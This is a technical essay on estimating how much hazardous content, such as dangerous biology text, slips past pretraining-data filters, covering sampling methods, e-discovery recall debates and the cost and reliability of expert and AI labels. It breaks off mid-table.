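The recall estimate from a sample depends heavily on how many relevant documents were already caught. Lilith Bat-Leah illustrates this in *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, an article for ACEDS, a professional association of e-discovery specialists. (TAR, or technology-assisted review, is the use of ranking software to find relevant files.) She imagines 100,000 unread documents, from which reviewers sample 383 and find five relevant ones. The two-sided 95% interval for the number of relevant documents left behind is 400 to 3,000. Recall is then between 91% and 99% if the reviewers had already found 30,000 relevant documents, but between 57% and 91% if they had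 found 4,000.

A modest audit of the biology filter could have given a tight bound on recall but only a loose one on leakage. If the filter caught about 3.9 million targets, as estimated earlier, finding no hits in 10,000 labeled documents would mean recall was at least 97%, even though as many as 113,000 targets might remain. With two hits, the more likely result, recall would be at least 94%. A developer who looked only at recall would think the filter excellent, even though the number of dangerous documents it missed might still be a concern.

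However, the 3.9 million estimate is uncertain because it relies on Llama's labels for a small part of the flagged documents. Using the blocklist's measured precision instead would give about 15 million or 20 million, depending on the test set, but those sets contained far too many targets to represent the web. O'Brien and colleagues also trained a model on data from a much more selective version of the filter, which removed a flagged document only if the second-stage classifier gave it a probability of at least 0.5. This version removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, also about 3.9 million. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the classifier was trained partly on Llama's labels, so the two figures could share errors.

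If experts accepted only a tenth of those documents as targets, the filter would have caught 390,000 targets, and finding none in the sample of 10,000 kept documents would guarantee only that recall is at least 78%. A stricter definition would presumably reduce the number of misses too, but a sample with no targets can't show by how much.

An auditor can fix part of this by also sampling the flagged documents. Suppose experts read 400 flagged documents and find 44 targets, then read 10,000 kept documents and find none. To keep the overall risk of error at 5%, the auditor can allow a 2.5% risk for each sample. Precision is then at least 8.1%, so the filter caught at least 2.8 million targets. The zero-hit bound becomes 3.7/n instead of 3/n, so at most about 139,000 targets remain among the kept documents, and recall is at least 95%.

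All this works because the target is common. Biology of this kind makes up about 1% of the corpus. In the worked example, where only 1 document in 50,000 is a target and the filter caught 19,000, a clean sample of 10,000 leaves room for 300,000 misses and guarantees recall of only 6%. When a filter keeps nearly everything, the number of labels needed for a recall guarantee is roughly

n ≈ 3 ÷ (prevalence × highest acceptable false-negative rate),

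again assuming no hits. Guaranteeing 95% recall takes about 6,000 labels at a prevalence of 1%, and 3 million at 1 in 50,000.

Sampling from the whole corpus does not avoid this problem. In *Engineering Quality and Reliability in Technology-Assisted Review*, Cormack and Grossman (2016) propose drawing random documents until ten relevant ones turn up, then running a search without knowledge of those ten until it has found them all. They prove that recall is then at least 70% with 95% reliability. This is the rule of three applied to ten targets, which limits the share missed to 3/10, or 30%. At 1% prevalence, finding the ten takes about 1,000 random documents. At 1 in 50,000, it takes about half a million. Guaranteeing 95% recall would need about 60 random targets, which brings the total back to 3 million documents at that prevalence.

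### Which recall intervals hold up

Many recall figures come with a two-sided interval instead of a one-sided bound, and some of these intervals are unreliable when targets are rare. Webber used simulation to compare nine ways of calculating them. For each of three kinds of task, he generated 1,000 collections with known recall and drew 1,000 samples of the retrieved and unretrieved documents in each collection. He then counted how often each method's 95% interval contained the true recall.

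The kind most like a training corpus imitated legal search, with 500,000 to 50 million documents, of which 0.3% to 11.5% were relevant. The simplest method, which treats recall as an ordinary proportion, produced intervals that contained the true recall only 70% of the time. For three methods based on the normal distribution, the figure was 83% to 90%. The other five methods all reached 95%. One of them, Koopman's, uses the ratio between the shares of relevant documents in the two piles. The other four are Bayesian, meaning they start with an assumption (a prior) about how common relevant documents are in each pile and update it with the sample. Webber recommended one of these, the beta-binomial with a half prior, because it was also accurate in small collections and was equally likely to err in either direction.

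The normal methods fail because they assume that the uncertainty is symmetrical and estimate its size from the sample. When a sample of unretrieved documents contains no hits, the unadjusted version estimates zero uncertainty about misses, so its interval contains only 100% recall. Webber's warning that small clean samples suggest perfect recall therefore applies to the interval as well as the estimate. The normal method can also give intervals that extend above 100%. For one team in a 2009 legal search competition, with estimated recall of 78%, the interval ran from 49% to 107%, while Webber's preferred method gave 45% to 93%.

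His comparison supports those five methods for rare targets, but 0.3% is 150 times the prevalence in the worked example. When targets are as rare as in that example, most samples contain no hits, and the choice of prior has a large effect on the Bayesian answer. For a clean sample, the half prior gives a one-sided 95% bound of about 1.9/n, while a prior that treats all elusion rates as equally likely gives about 3/n. For the 375 million documents, those bounds are 72,000 and 113,000 misses.

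Webber also wanted intervals that contain the true value 95% of the time on average across many situations. A safety audit has more use for a method that does so at least 95% of the time in every situation, which Webber left to future work. Clopper-Pearson provides this guarantee for the elusion rate, and Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari extend exact methods of this kind to recall. These methods are somewhat overcautious. In Webber's illustration with samples of 20, the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval contained the true value 97.7% of the time on average instead of 95%.

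He also found that when recall is high, most of the labels should go to unretrieved documents. In one set of simulations, a split of 20% retrieved and 80% unretrieved gave intervals close to the narrowest possible. He still expected intervals for large collections with rare targets to be wide, sometimes too wide to seem useful, and thought this made publishing them even more important.

### The case against relying on elusion tests

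Some e-discovery specialists want lawyers to stop using elusion tests. O'Halloran and colleagues compared two document-search tools in an Irish lawsuit over an insurer's collapse, using 169,000 documents and ten categories of request. For one tool, they estimated recall with an elusion test and with a broader test, in which an independent reader judged samples from every group of documents, including those reviewers had marked relevant or irrelevant, without seeing the earlier decisions.

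| Request | Recall from elusion test | Recall from sampling all groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 65% |
| 3 | 89% | 69% |
| 4 | 40% | 54% |
| 5 | 40% | 24% |
| 7 | 67% | 42% |
| 9 | 91% | 55% |

The elusion test gave the higher figure for five of the six requests that had both measurements, by 16 to 36 percentage points. O'Halloran and colleagues attribute this to four flaws. Small samples contain few hits when relevant documents are rare. When relevant documents are common, even a substantial number of hits barely lowers the estimate. The original reviewers often judge the sample too, so they aren't independent, and they know they aren't supposed to find anything.

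Using an upper confidence bound addresses much of the complaint about small samples, because a small clean sample then gives a weak guarantee instead of a high recall estimate. The concern about biased readers is plausible, but the data presented for it only partly support it. When an independent reader judged the same elusion samples, estimated recall rose for six of the ten requests and fell for three. For request 9 it fell from 91% to 40%, so a few disputed labels can change the estimate substantially.

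More generally, a legal elusion test doesn't measure mistakes in the documents people have already read. Douglas Forrest, a consultant who advises plaintiffs' lawyers, gives a hypothetical example in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* (2026). Reviewers mark 250,000 documents relevant and 750,000 irrelevant, and leave 4 million unread. A sample suggests that 80,000 of the unread documents are relevant, so estimated recall is 250,000 ÷ 330,000, or 76%. But if only 225,000 of the documents marked relevant really are, and 300,000 of those marked irrelevant are in fact relevant, true recall is 225,000 ÷ 605,000, or 37%. Forrest reports that courts in two large American cases, over Uber and over insulin prices, rejected plans to rely on an elusion sample alone and required samples from all three groups.

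Defenders reply that the test is sound if people use it for the right question. Bat-Leah prefers it because every document in the sample counts towards the estimate, whereas recall estimated from a sample of the whole collection depends only on the few relevant documents in that sample. Her examples state that reviewers labelled everything correctly. Forrest also quotes a 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, in which an elusion sample gave 100% recall and a blind expert review of a random sample from the full collection gave 64%. Redgrave's lawyers write that the figures "are not contradictory; they answer different questions." The elusion sample showed that the software had discarded few relevant documents, if any. The lower figure also counted as missed the relevant documents that the software had found but human reviewers had then wrongly rejected.

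A training-data filter has no human reviewers to make such mistakes, and if the kept pile includes everything the model trains on, a random sample of it covers every kind of miss. The danger is defining that pile too narrowly. The more selective version of the biology filter sent 8.42% of the pretraining documents to its second stage, a classifier, and removed 0.94%. The classifier therefore approved about 31 million documents for training even though they contained blocked terms. An auditor who sampled only the 375 million documents that the blocklist had passed would repeat the lawyers' mistake and leave out the documents most likely to be misses.

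## How do stratified and importance sampling reduce the labels needed?

A plain random sample gives every kept document the same chance of selection, even though an auditor usually has some idea where the misses are. In the biology filter, for example, the 31 million documents that the second stage approved are more likely to be misses than the 375 million that the blocklist passed. With stratified sampling, the auditor draws a separate random sample from each group, or stratum, labels a larger share of the group where misses are more likely, and combines the results. Importance sampling goes further and gives each document its own chance of selection. Both methods can match the precision of a plain sample with several times fewer labels, but only if the signal that guides the sampling points towards most of the misses.

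### Sampling by score band

Many classifiers give every document a score, so an auditor can form strata from bands of scores before reading any documents. Other signals can also define strata. In the biology filter, the kept documents that contain only one blocked term would make a natural stratum.

The auditor labels n_h randomly chosen documents in each stratum h and finds the share of them that are misses, p_h. Multiplying that share by the number of kept documents in the stratum, N_h, and adding up the strata gives the estimate:

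estimated misses = Σ N_h × p_h

Suppose a filter has kept 1 billion documents and the auditor can afford 10,000 labels:

| Score band | Kept documents | Labels | Hits | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the threshold | 1 million | 2,000 | 40 | 20,000 |
| Middle | 49 million | 3,000 | 2 | 32,700 |
| Lowest | 950 million | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 billion | 10,000 | 42 | 52,700 |

If the true number of misses is 52,700, a plain sample of 10,000 would contain about 0.5 misses on average. It would contain none 59% of the time, giving an estimate of zero. Otherwise, each miss in the sample would add 100,000 to the estimate.

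The precision of the stratified estimate depends on its variance:

variance = Σ N_h² × p_h × (1 − p_h) ÷ n_h

The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the truth. In the example it is about 23,300, compared with 72,600 for the plain sample. A plain sample would need about 97,000 labels to reach the same standard error.

Almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the middle band, where each of the two hits represents about 16,300 documents. The 40 hits near the threshold improve the estimate only for the smallest band. The lowest band's sample contained no hits, so the formula gives it zero variance, as if the band were known to be empty. This makes the tenfold saving look more certain than it is.

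### Neyman's allocation rule

The auditor also has to decide how to divide the labels among the strata. The statistician Jerzy Neyman gave his name to the rule that minimizes the variance for a total of n labels:

n_h = n × N_h × S_h ÷ Σ (N_k × S_k), where S_h = √(p_h × (1 − p_h))

The sum in the denominator runs over all the strata. Larger strata get more labels, and so do strata that mix misses with harmless text. When misses are rare, S_h is close to the square root of p_h, so if misses are 100 times as common in one stratum as in another, the auditor should read ten times as large a share of the first stratum.

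The rule requires the miss rates, which the auditor is trying to estimate. With the rates from the example, it would assign about 1,000 labels to the band near the threshold, 9,000 to the middle band and none to the lowest. But if the lowest band actually contains one miss per 100,000 documents, or 9,500 misses in all, the best division would be about 300, 2,900 and 6,800. A sample of 5,000 documents from that band would contain no misses 95% of the time, so the auditor can't tell which division is right.

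The usual solution is to label a small pilot sample first. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) do this in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, a study of how social media companies could report their moderation accuracy under EU law. They label a few documents in every stratum, estimate the rates, and use Neyman's rule to decide where more labels should go. They add one imaginary hit and one imaginary non-hit to each stratum's pilot, so that a stratum with no hits still gets more labels.

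Kumar and Raj (2016), in *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources*, tested both a single pilot and an iterative version that assigns labels in small batches and updates the rates after each batch. The iterative version reduced the variance by a further 5% to 18%, and its results depended less on pilot size. Bennett and Carvalho (2010), in *Online Stratified Sampling*, had developed a similar iterative method for classifiers that run on the web, where collections change often. They used it to estimate precision, which is easier than finding misses.

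Reusing a pilot's labels in the final estimate can bias it. Suppose 1% of a stratum's documents are misses, and the auditor labels 50 documents, stopping if none are misses and labelling 450 more otherwise. The pilot will contain no misses 61% of the time, and the auditor will record a rate of zero. When it does contain misses, the extra labels pull the unusually high pilot rate back towards 1%. The recorded rate therefore averages only 0.46%, less than half the true rate. An auditor can avoid this bias by using the pilot only to decide how many labels each stratum gets, then estimating the rates from fresh labels.

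### What happens when the classifier is poor

The scores that define the strata often come from the classifier under audit, but they only determine which documents go into which stratum. Within each stratum, the auditor draws documents at random and a person judges them, so the sample's miss rate is correct on average however badly the classifier performs. Multiplying each stratum's rate by its known size and adding the results gives a total that is also correct on average. As Wei and colleagues put it, a poor classifier makes the estimate less efficient but "cannot introduce statistical bias." This assumes that the labels are right and that the auditor samples every stratum. Leaving out a stratum because its scores are low biases the estimate.

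A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise. If its scores were meaningless, misses would be equally common in every band. With 52,700 misses and the same division of labels, the standard error would then be about 98,000, compared with 72,600 for the plain sample, because half the labels would go to 5% of the documents even though misses were no more common there.

Dividing the labels in proportion to the size of each stratum avoids this risk. Kumar and Raj show that when the strata are large, proportional allocation is never less precise than a plain sample, and that its advantage grows as the strata differ more. In tests that estimated overall accuracy, they compared it with equal allocation, which gives every stratum the same number of labels. On a collection of about 700,000 news texts, a plain sample needed 284 labels to come within one percentage point of the true accuracy, proportional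 allocation needed 218, and equal allocation 118. On another dataset, equal allocation was less precise than a plain sample for most of the ways they formed the strata.

Proportional allocation is safe but almost useless when misses are very rare. In the three-band example, it would assign 10 labels to the band near the threshold, 490 to the middle band and 9,500 to the lowest, reducing the variance by less than 1% compared with a plain sample. To gain much, the auditor has to read far more of the risky documents than their share of the corpus, which requires trusting the classifier to some extent.

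An estimator that is correct on average can still be far off in every individual audit. If the lowest band contains 9,500 misses, about 95% of audits with 5,000 labels there will turn up no misses and produce an estimate of zero, while nearly all the others will turn up one and produce an estimate of 190,000.

### How much stratification has saved

Wei and colleagues tested the method on about 1.7 million news-site comments that people had already labelled for toxicity. They built a simple keyword filter that caught about a third of the toxic comments; 4.1% of the comments it kept were toxic. They then used a separate language model, trained on labelled comments, to form strata. The best design needed about half as many labels as a plain sample to estimate the share of toxic comments among those kept to within 20% of its true value. Poor choices of strata and allocation saved no labels.

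They also applied the method to personal attacks in six Reddit communities and calculated savings of 15% to 42%. The model that scored the comments was trained on text from a different community, so its scores were useful even on text somewhat unlike its training data.

These reductions come from settings where misses are common. Wei and colleagues calculate that a plain sample needs about 96,000 labels to estimate a rate of one in 1,000 to within 20%. By the same formula, estimating a rate of one in a million would take about 96 million labels, and the audit would still be too expensive with half that many. Larger reductions require a score that concentrates most of the misses in a small group of documents.

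*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (Gray, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025), from the Reserve Bank of Australia, reports a bigger gain in a simulation. The bank's classifier finds paragraphs about wages in notes from interviews with firms. The researchers simulated 400,000 paragraphs, about 7% of which scored above 0.9, and compared 600 labels drawn at random with 60 labels from each of ten score bands. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average estimate of recall was almost exactly right for both methods, but what the paper calls the variance of the estimate was 0.034 with random sampling and 0.014 with score bands.

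Those figures are probably standard deviations. If so, stratification was as precise as a plain sample with about six times as many labels. A plain sample of 600 would contain about 40 paragraphs on wages, which at 95% recall gives a standard deviation of about 0.034. Gray and colleagues based the simulated rates on spot checks of the real notes, which found that paragraphs scoring below 0.6 were very rarely about wages. The simulation therefore shows how well stratification works when few targets have low scores, but not whether that was true of the real notes.

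### Importance sampling

Importance sampling replaces the bands with an individual probability of selection for each document. The auditor corrects for the uneven probabilities by weighting each hit by the inverse of its own:

estimated misses = (1 ÷ n) × Σ (y_i ÷ q_i)

Here y_i is 1 if the i-th document drawn is a miss and 0 otherwise, and q_i is the probability of choosing that document on any one draw.

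Suppose an auditor has 1,000 kept documents, of which 100 look suspicious. Unknown to the auditor, there are ten misses, eight of them in the suspicious group. The auditor makes 100 draws, each equally likely to come from the suspicious group or from the rest. Each draw therefore has a 1/200 chance of picking any particular suspicious document and a 1/1,800 chance of picking any particular document from the rest. The auditor weights each hit by the inverse of its probability, divided by the 100 draws, so a hit counts as two misses in the suspicious group and as 18 in the rest.

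A typical audit would draw four hits from the suspicious group and none from the rest, giving an estimate of eight. About one audit in ten would also draw a hit from the rest, which would add 18 to its estimate, for a total of 26 if it had the typical four hits from the suspicious group. Over many audits, the estimates average exactly ten, and their variance is about half that of estimates from 100 plain draws.

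Stratified sampling with unequal allocation uses the same idea, but gives every document in a stratum the same probability of selection. *Active Estimation of F-Measures* (Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer, 2010) derives the best probabilities for a family of measures that includes precision, recall and F1. For recall, the best probability of selecting a kept document is proportional to the square root of its chance of being a target, as in Neyman's rule for rare misses. If recall is about 95%, a kept document should be 19 times as likely to be selected as a flagged one with the same chance of being a target. This fits Webber's finding that most labels should go to unretrieved documents when recall is high.

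Sampling probabilities can also reflect how much each miss matters. *Detecting Adversarial Advertisements in the Wild* (Sculley, Otey and colleagues, 2011) describes how a team at Google divided adverts into bins, gave widely seen ones a higher chance of review, and used weights to correct the estimates. The team reports that this scheme increased the impact of its expert reviewers by 50%. An auditor measuring leakage in tokens could similarly favour documents that are long or repeated many times in the training set.

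Importance sampling can save a lot of labels when the classifier's probabilities are reasonable. Sawade, Landwehr and colleagues (2010), in *Active Risk Estimation*, tested it on a spam filter trained on older emails, whose error rate on newer ones was about 2.5%. Their method is more likely to sample emails the filter is unsure about. With 70 labels, it estimated the error rate about as accurately as 200 labels on emails drawn uniformly at random.

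They also tried a simpler classifier, naive Bayes, that was often extremely confident and wrong. With it, plain sampling gave more accurate estimates than importance sampling, which "rarely selects such over-confident misses" because it favors items whose scores suggest a likely error. This matters for a training-data filter because a dangerous document with a score near zero is an over-confident miss.

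### Adaptive versions

An adaptive method updates its sampling probabilities as labels come in, so it depends less on the original scores. *In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS* (2017) describes a method that groups items into strata by score, then adjusts how often it samples each stratum as the labels show which ones are informative. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, extended this approach to a wider range of measures, including recall. After each batch of labels, their method updates a statistical model of how common targets are in each of 256 score bands, using labels from each band to improve the estimates for neighbouring bands as well.

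One of their tests used about 54,000 pairs of records from two sources, and roughly one pair in 1,000 described the same item. With the same number of labels, plain sampling gave a mean squared error for the estimated F1 score at least ten times as large as importance sampling did. Stratified sampling did about as badly as plain sampling, probably because they used proportional allocation, which gives few extra labels to the bands that contain the targets. The adaptive method was best or tied for best on six of seven datasets. Adapting improved the estimates little when the original scores were accurate.

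That is strong evidence for adaptive sampling at a prevalence of one in 1,000, but a training corpus is a much harder case. The test collection contained only about 50 true matches, and a few thousand labels covered a substantial share of its pairs. With 10,000 labels and 1 billion documents, an auditor reads one document in 100,000. The method adapts using the matches it finds, and it may find none in the lowest band.

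*Low-Shot Validation* (Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues, 2021) studied image categories that make up 0.1% or less of a collection. Its method corrects the classifier's probabilities using the labels collected so far, uses the corrected probabilities to choose more images to label, and repeats. It needed up to ten times fewer labels than competing methods and could estimate F1 fairly well with fewer than 100 labels.

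Part of that saving comes from ignoring most of the collection. The method samples only from the highest-scoring images, and each round it widens the range by three times the number the classifier flagged. Poms and colleagues acknowledge that this may undersample false negatives, but they found that the gain in precision far outweighed the bias. The method is reasonable for a quick check on an image classifier whose errors mostly have high scores, but it would be a bad way to audit a weapons filter. With 190,000 flagged documents, as in the worked example from the start, it would reach 10,000 labels in ten rounds, and by then its range would cover about 6 million documents. Weighting can't correct for missed content in the other 99.4% of the corpus, because those documents would have no chance of being selected.

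The guarantees behind importance sampling require that every possible miss have some chance of selection. Marchant and Rubinstein build a minimum probability of selection into their method. They also suggest mixing in plain random draws if the auditor may want to reuse the labels for a different measure. Plain draws also limit how much one hit can change the estimate. If half of 10,000 draws are plain, no hit in a pile of 1 billion can count for more than 200,000 misses, compared with 100,000 in an entirely plain sample.

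A developer comparing several filters can save labels by reusing them. Poms and colleagues found that labels chosen for one image classifier also worked for two others trained for the same task. The resulting estimates had at most double the mean squared error of estimates from labels chosen specifically for those classifiers. The same would probably hold for similar text filters, as long as the developer doesn't tune any of them on the audit labels.

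The confidence intervals in most of this work are approximate and become exact only as the number of labels grows. Sawade and colleagues found that their intervals contained the true error rate less often than they should have, partly because small samples with no errors gave intervals of zero width. Webber found the same flaw in intervals based on the normal distribution.

### The lowest band

The same thing happens in the lowest band of the three-band example, where a sample of 5,000 from 950 million documents contained no misses. A standard 95% interval for the total, about 7,000 to 98,000 misses, is calculated as if the whole band contained none.

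By the rule of three, no hits in 5,000 labels gives the lowest band an upper confidence bound of 3/5,000 of its 950 million documents, or about 570,000 misses. That is more than ten times the estimate for the whole corpus. It is also higher than the plain audit's bound for all three bands together, which is 300,000 if its 10,000 labels include no hits and about 470,000 if they include one. The stratified audit's bound for all three bands is higher still, at about 790,000, even if the auditor allots most of the 5% risk of error to the lowest band.

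The stratified bound is weaker because the lowest band contains 95% of the documents but received only half the labels. The other half made the estimate more precise but left fewer labels for the band that determines the bound. An auditor therefore has to decide whether the estimate or the bound matters more. For comparing two versions of a filter or tracking leakage over time, it makes sense to concentrate labels in the upper bands, where hits are common enough to count. If the goal is to rule out a large number of misses, most of the labels should go to the lowest band, and stratification then saves few labels. Lowering that band's bound to 1,000 misses would take 2.85 million labels with no hits.

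The estimate also depends on the lowest band. If that band contained 9,500 misses, fewer than a fifth of the revised total, the variance would be lower than a plain sample's by a factor of less than three, instead of almost ten.

A study at Los Alamos National Laboratory shows how easily a sample can miss known errors. In *Bayesian Stratified Sampling to Assess Corpus Utility*, Hochberg, Scovel and colleagues wanted to know how many of 45,820 items in an electronic archive of the US *Federal Register* were real documents rather than title pages, indexes and similar material. They used a short program to sort the items into two strata and already knew that it had misplaced some. They read 15 apparent non-documents and 185 apparent documents and, to their surprise, found no errors in either group.

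Stratification still narrowed their 95% interval from more than 3,100 documents to fewer than 1,000. They avoided a zero-width interval by combining the sample with their prior expectations about each stratum, which is sensible when those expectations come from experience with the collection. In a filter audit, however, the prior for the lowest band would largely be a guess about the misses the audit is meant to measure, and if the sample contained no hits, that guess would strongly affect the estimate.

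### Which misses have low scores

Some documents have low scores because they are plainly harmless, and others because the classifier can't recognise what they contain. Several kinds of target document could fall into the second group:

- **Other languages.** A classifier trained mainly on English may give a Korean laboratory manual a score near zero. An English blocklist may not match any of its words.
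- **Code and data.** A program or table can contain hazardous technical information with hardly any of the prose that the classifier learned to look for.
- **Euphemism and slang.** People who want to avoid attention may use invented names or deliberate misspellings. Others simply word things differently, as people did in the lawsuit that Blair and Maron studied.
- **Scanning errors.** Software that converts scanned pages into text can garble technical terms or split them across lines, so an old textbook may be readable to a person but not match the blocklist.

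None of the filtering projects described earlier took a random sample of its kept documents, so the number of such misses is unknown. It may be very small, but labeling more documents near the threshold won't help estimate it, because these misses don't score near the threshold.

One remedy is to form strata from something other than the score. Google's reviewers separated adverts by language, and then separated new adverts from older ones within each language. They then formed bins with a score that combined the outputs of many models, and took some adverts from every bin. A corpus auditor could similarly set apart foreign-language text, code and poorly scanned documents. Suppose 30 million documents are in a language that the classifier handles badly. If experts who can read the language label 3,000 of them and find no target content, that would show that the group contains at most 30,000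 misses. Such a bound is useful for a known weakness, but adding up separate bounds for many such groups soon produces a large total.

A second score can also help if it makes different mistakes from the first. It might come from a model trained on many languages, or from a measure of how closely a document's meaning resembles that of known targets. A second classifier trained on the same scientific papers as the first would be less useful, because it would probably miss the same documents. Katariya, Iyer and Sarawagi take a related approach in *Active Evaluation of Classifiers on Large Datasets*. They learn to group items on which the classifier is likely to be similarly accurate, and refine the groups as they collect more labels.

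Suppose a second score flags 10 million suspicious documents in the lowest band, and the auditor moves 2,000 of the band's 5,000 labels to them. If ten of those 2,000 labels are hits, the 10 million documents contain about 50,000 misses, and the estimate for the whole corpus rises from 52,700 to 102,700. The audit has found a serious weakness that the first score did not reveal, and the developer can use the hits to improve the filter. But the other 940 million documents in the band have low scores on both measures. With no hits in the remaining 3,000 labels, the upper bound for that group is 940,000 misses, which is higher than the bound of 570,000 for the whole band before the auditor moved any labels.

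## What do expert labels cost, and what happens when they are wrong?

Ruling out more than 1,000 misses in the biology filter's kept pile would take 1.13 million labels. At two minutes a document, that is about 37,700 hours of work, which would cost $3.8 million if experts charged $100 an hour.

The two minutes are an assumption, and the time needed varies a lot between documents. A reader can dismiss a recipe in seconds, but hazardous technical text takes much longer to judge. In *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), three doctoral candidates judged AI answers to 173 high-risk scientific questions. Each sample took 1.47 hours on average, plus 0.62 hours for every round of quality review. The candidates had to check facts, identify the steps that would stop someone from acting on the answer, and score the harm on several scales, so an auditor who only has to decide yes or no could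 go faster.

Even so, a few difficult documents can use up most of the budget. If 99% of documents take 20 seconds and 1% take an hour and a half, a sample of 10,000 takes about 205 hours, and the difficult 1% accounts for 150 of them.

Researchers also restrict who can read dangerous material, because sending weapons-related text to a large pool of contractors would spread it further. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a biosecurity test for AI systems, has two public pairs of examples, but access to its full set of 107 evaluations is restricted. Researchers have to apply for the collection of papers that O'Brien and colleagues used to build their blocklist. Such limits are sensible, but they make it harder for outsiders to check a developer's labels. An audit that finds misses also produces a list of the documents the developer was worried about, which someone has to keep secure.

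Many countries ban possession of sexual abuse material involving children, and Canada's ban covers some written works, so a developer may have to leave the labelling to organisations legally permitted to handle it. Reading abusive text all day can also distress reviewers, who then need shorter shifts and support.

### How often experts agree

Experts who read the same hazardous text often reach different verdicts. Researchers usually measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

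kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two readers would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

In *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities in language models, three specialists in chemical and biological safety scored 50 conversations and 50 potentially harmful answers. Their agreement was good but far from perfect, with a kappa of 0.71 on the conversations and 0.68 on the answers. One specialist gave consistently lower scores than the other two, and in an audit such a difference would change the number of hits.

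How much experts agree depends heavily on how the question is worded. When Li and colleagues asked their experts how harmful an answer was overall, agreement was only 0.57 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. It was 0.81 when they asked how far someone could carry out the instructions, and 0.77 when they asked how much the answer added to public knowledge. The researchers think the experts weighed these two factors differently when judging overall harm. An auditor would therefore probably get more consistent labels by asking several narrow questions than by asking whether a document is dangerous.

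Experts can disagree completely even about published science. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts assessed papers on microbes and cancer. No two experts gave the same answer in 7.7% of multiple-choice judgements and 19.8% of rating-scale judgements.

These studies used difficult texts, and experts surely make fewer errors on ordinary web pages. But raw agreement on those pages is weak evidence of accuracy. If two reviewers each marked one document in 1,000 as a target at random, they would agree on 99.8% of documents because both would pass nearly everything, yet their kappa would be zero.

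### False marks can swamp real targets

Suppose one kept document in a million is a target, and a careful expert wrongly marks one harmless document in 1,000. A sample of 1.13 million documents would then produce about 1,130 false marks and perhaps one real target. An auditor who counted every mark as a real target would conclude that 1 billion kept documents contained about a million missed targets, when the true number was 1,000.

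The standard correction for such errors is a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

true rate = (marked rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of real targets that reviewers mark, and specificity is the share of harmless documents that they leave unmarked. The numerator subtracts the expected false marks, and the denominator corrects for targets that reviewers missed.

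Fiedler (2026) warns in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the correction is unstable when the denominator is small, because the variance grows with the inverse square of the denominator. Good reviewers avoid this problem, since 80% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity give a denominator of about 0.8. In a filter audit, the correction is unstable because the numerator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers.

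Suppose the auditor tests the reviewers on 10,000 documents that are certainly harmless, and they wrongly mark ten as harmful. The estimated rate of false marks is 1,000 per million, with a standard error of about 316 per million. That error is too large for the auditor to detect a true rate of one miss per million by subtracting the false marks. For a pile of 1 billion documents, the standard error of the corrected estimate is about 400,000 misses, and nearly half of such audits would report a negative number of misses. Reducing the standard error of the false-mark rate to one per million would take a billion harmless test documents.

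Borrowing error rates from another setting is risky too. Fiedler had an AI model, Mistral Large, judge two other models' answers to biology questions. The judge and the subject were the same, but the denominator in the formula was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. An auditor who measured the rate of false marks on difficult biology papers could subtract far too much when using that rate to correct a sample of ordinary web pages.

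### Second review, and the targets reviewers miss

A better remedy is to have a second, more careful group of reviewers check every marked document. Even at the roughly two hours per document that Li and colleagues needed for annotation and one round of review, checking 1,130 documents would take about 2,400 hours, adding only 6% to the time spent on the first reading. But these reviewers have to be accurate too. If they wrongly confirm one false mark in 100, about 11 false targets will remain alongside the single real one.

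Discussion can resolve some disagreements. Two reviewers in *ROBoto2* (2025) separately assessed the risk of bias in 20 clinical trials, and one was more cautious than the other. They then met, went back to the official guidance and reached full agreement. This means they were applying the same standard, but it doesn't prove their final answers were right.

Reviewing only the documents that the first reader marked as targets can lower the count but never raise it, because nobody rechecks a target that the first reader labeled harmless. This gives the audit the same verification bias that affected the biology filter's test set.

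The effect on the zero-hit bound is easy to calculate. If reviewers recognise 80% of targets, the chance that a random document produces a genuine hit is 0.8p instead of p. Setting (1 − 0.8p)^n to 5% gives

p ≈ 3 ÷ (0.8n) = 3.75 ÷ n.

If reviewers overlook a fifth of the targets, 10,000 labels with no hits for the biology filter would mean there could be up to 141,000 misses instead of 113,000, and ruling out more than 1,000 misses would take 1.41 million labels. If the second reviewers also reject one real target in ten, only 72% of targets survive both stages and the bound is 4.2/n. These increases are modest, and overlooking a fifth of the targets distorts an audit much less than wrongly marking one harmless document in 1,000 as a target.

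However, the auditor needs evidence for the 80% figure. Re-reading the documents the reviewers passed would be impractical, because at one target per million they would overlook only one target in every five million documents. Instead, the auditor can mix known targets into the reading queue and count how many the reviewers mark. If they mark 40 out of 50, sensitivity could still be as low as 68% at 95% confidence, which raises the bound to about 4.4/n. Even this bound may be too low, because somebody has already recognised the known targets, so they may be easier to spot than the rest.

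### How well AI judges match people

Labels from language models are far cheaper than labels from experts. In *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026), researchers paid about $6 for OpenAI's o3 to label 6,554 pairs of images and captions as matching or not. A million labels at that price would cost about $900, although most web documents are longer than a caption. But o3 rejected about a third of the pairs that an expert accepted.

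Other recent comparisons vary widely in subject. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) covers whether chatbot replies break written rules, and *MHSafeEval* (2026) covers harm in AI counselling. *NormasTCU* (2026) and *TRUE* (2025) both cover the relevance of search results, and *NormasTCU* uses texts in Brazilian Portuguese.

| Study | What the judges assessed | Kappa between people | Kappa between AI and people |
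|---|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Breach of a written rule | 0.76 | 0.71 |
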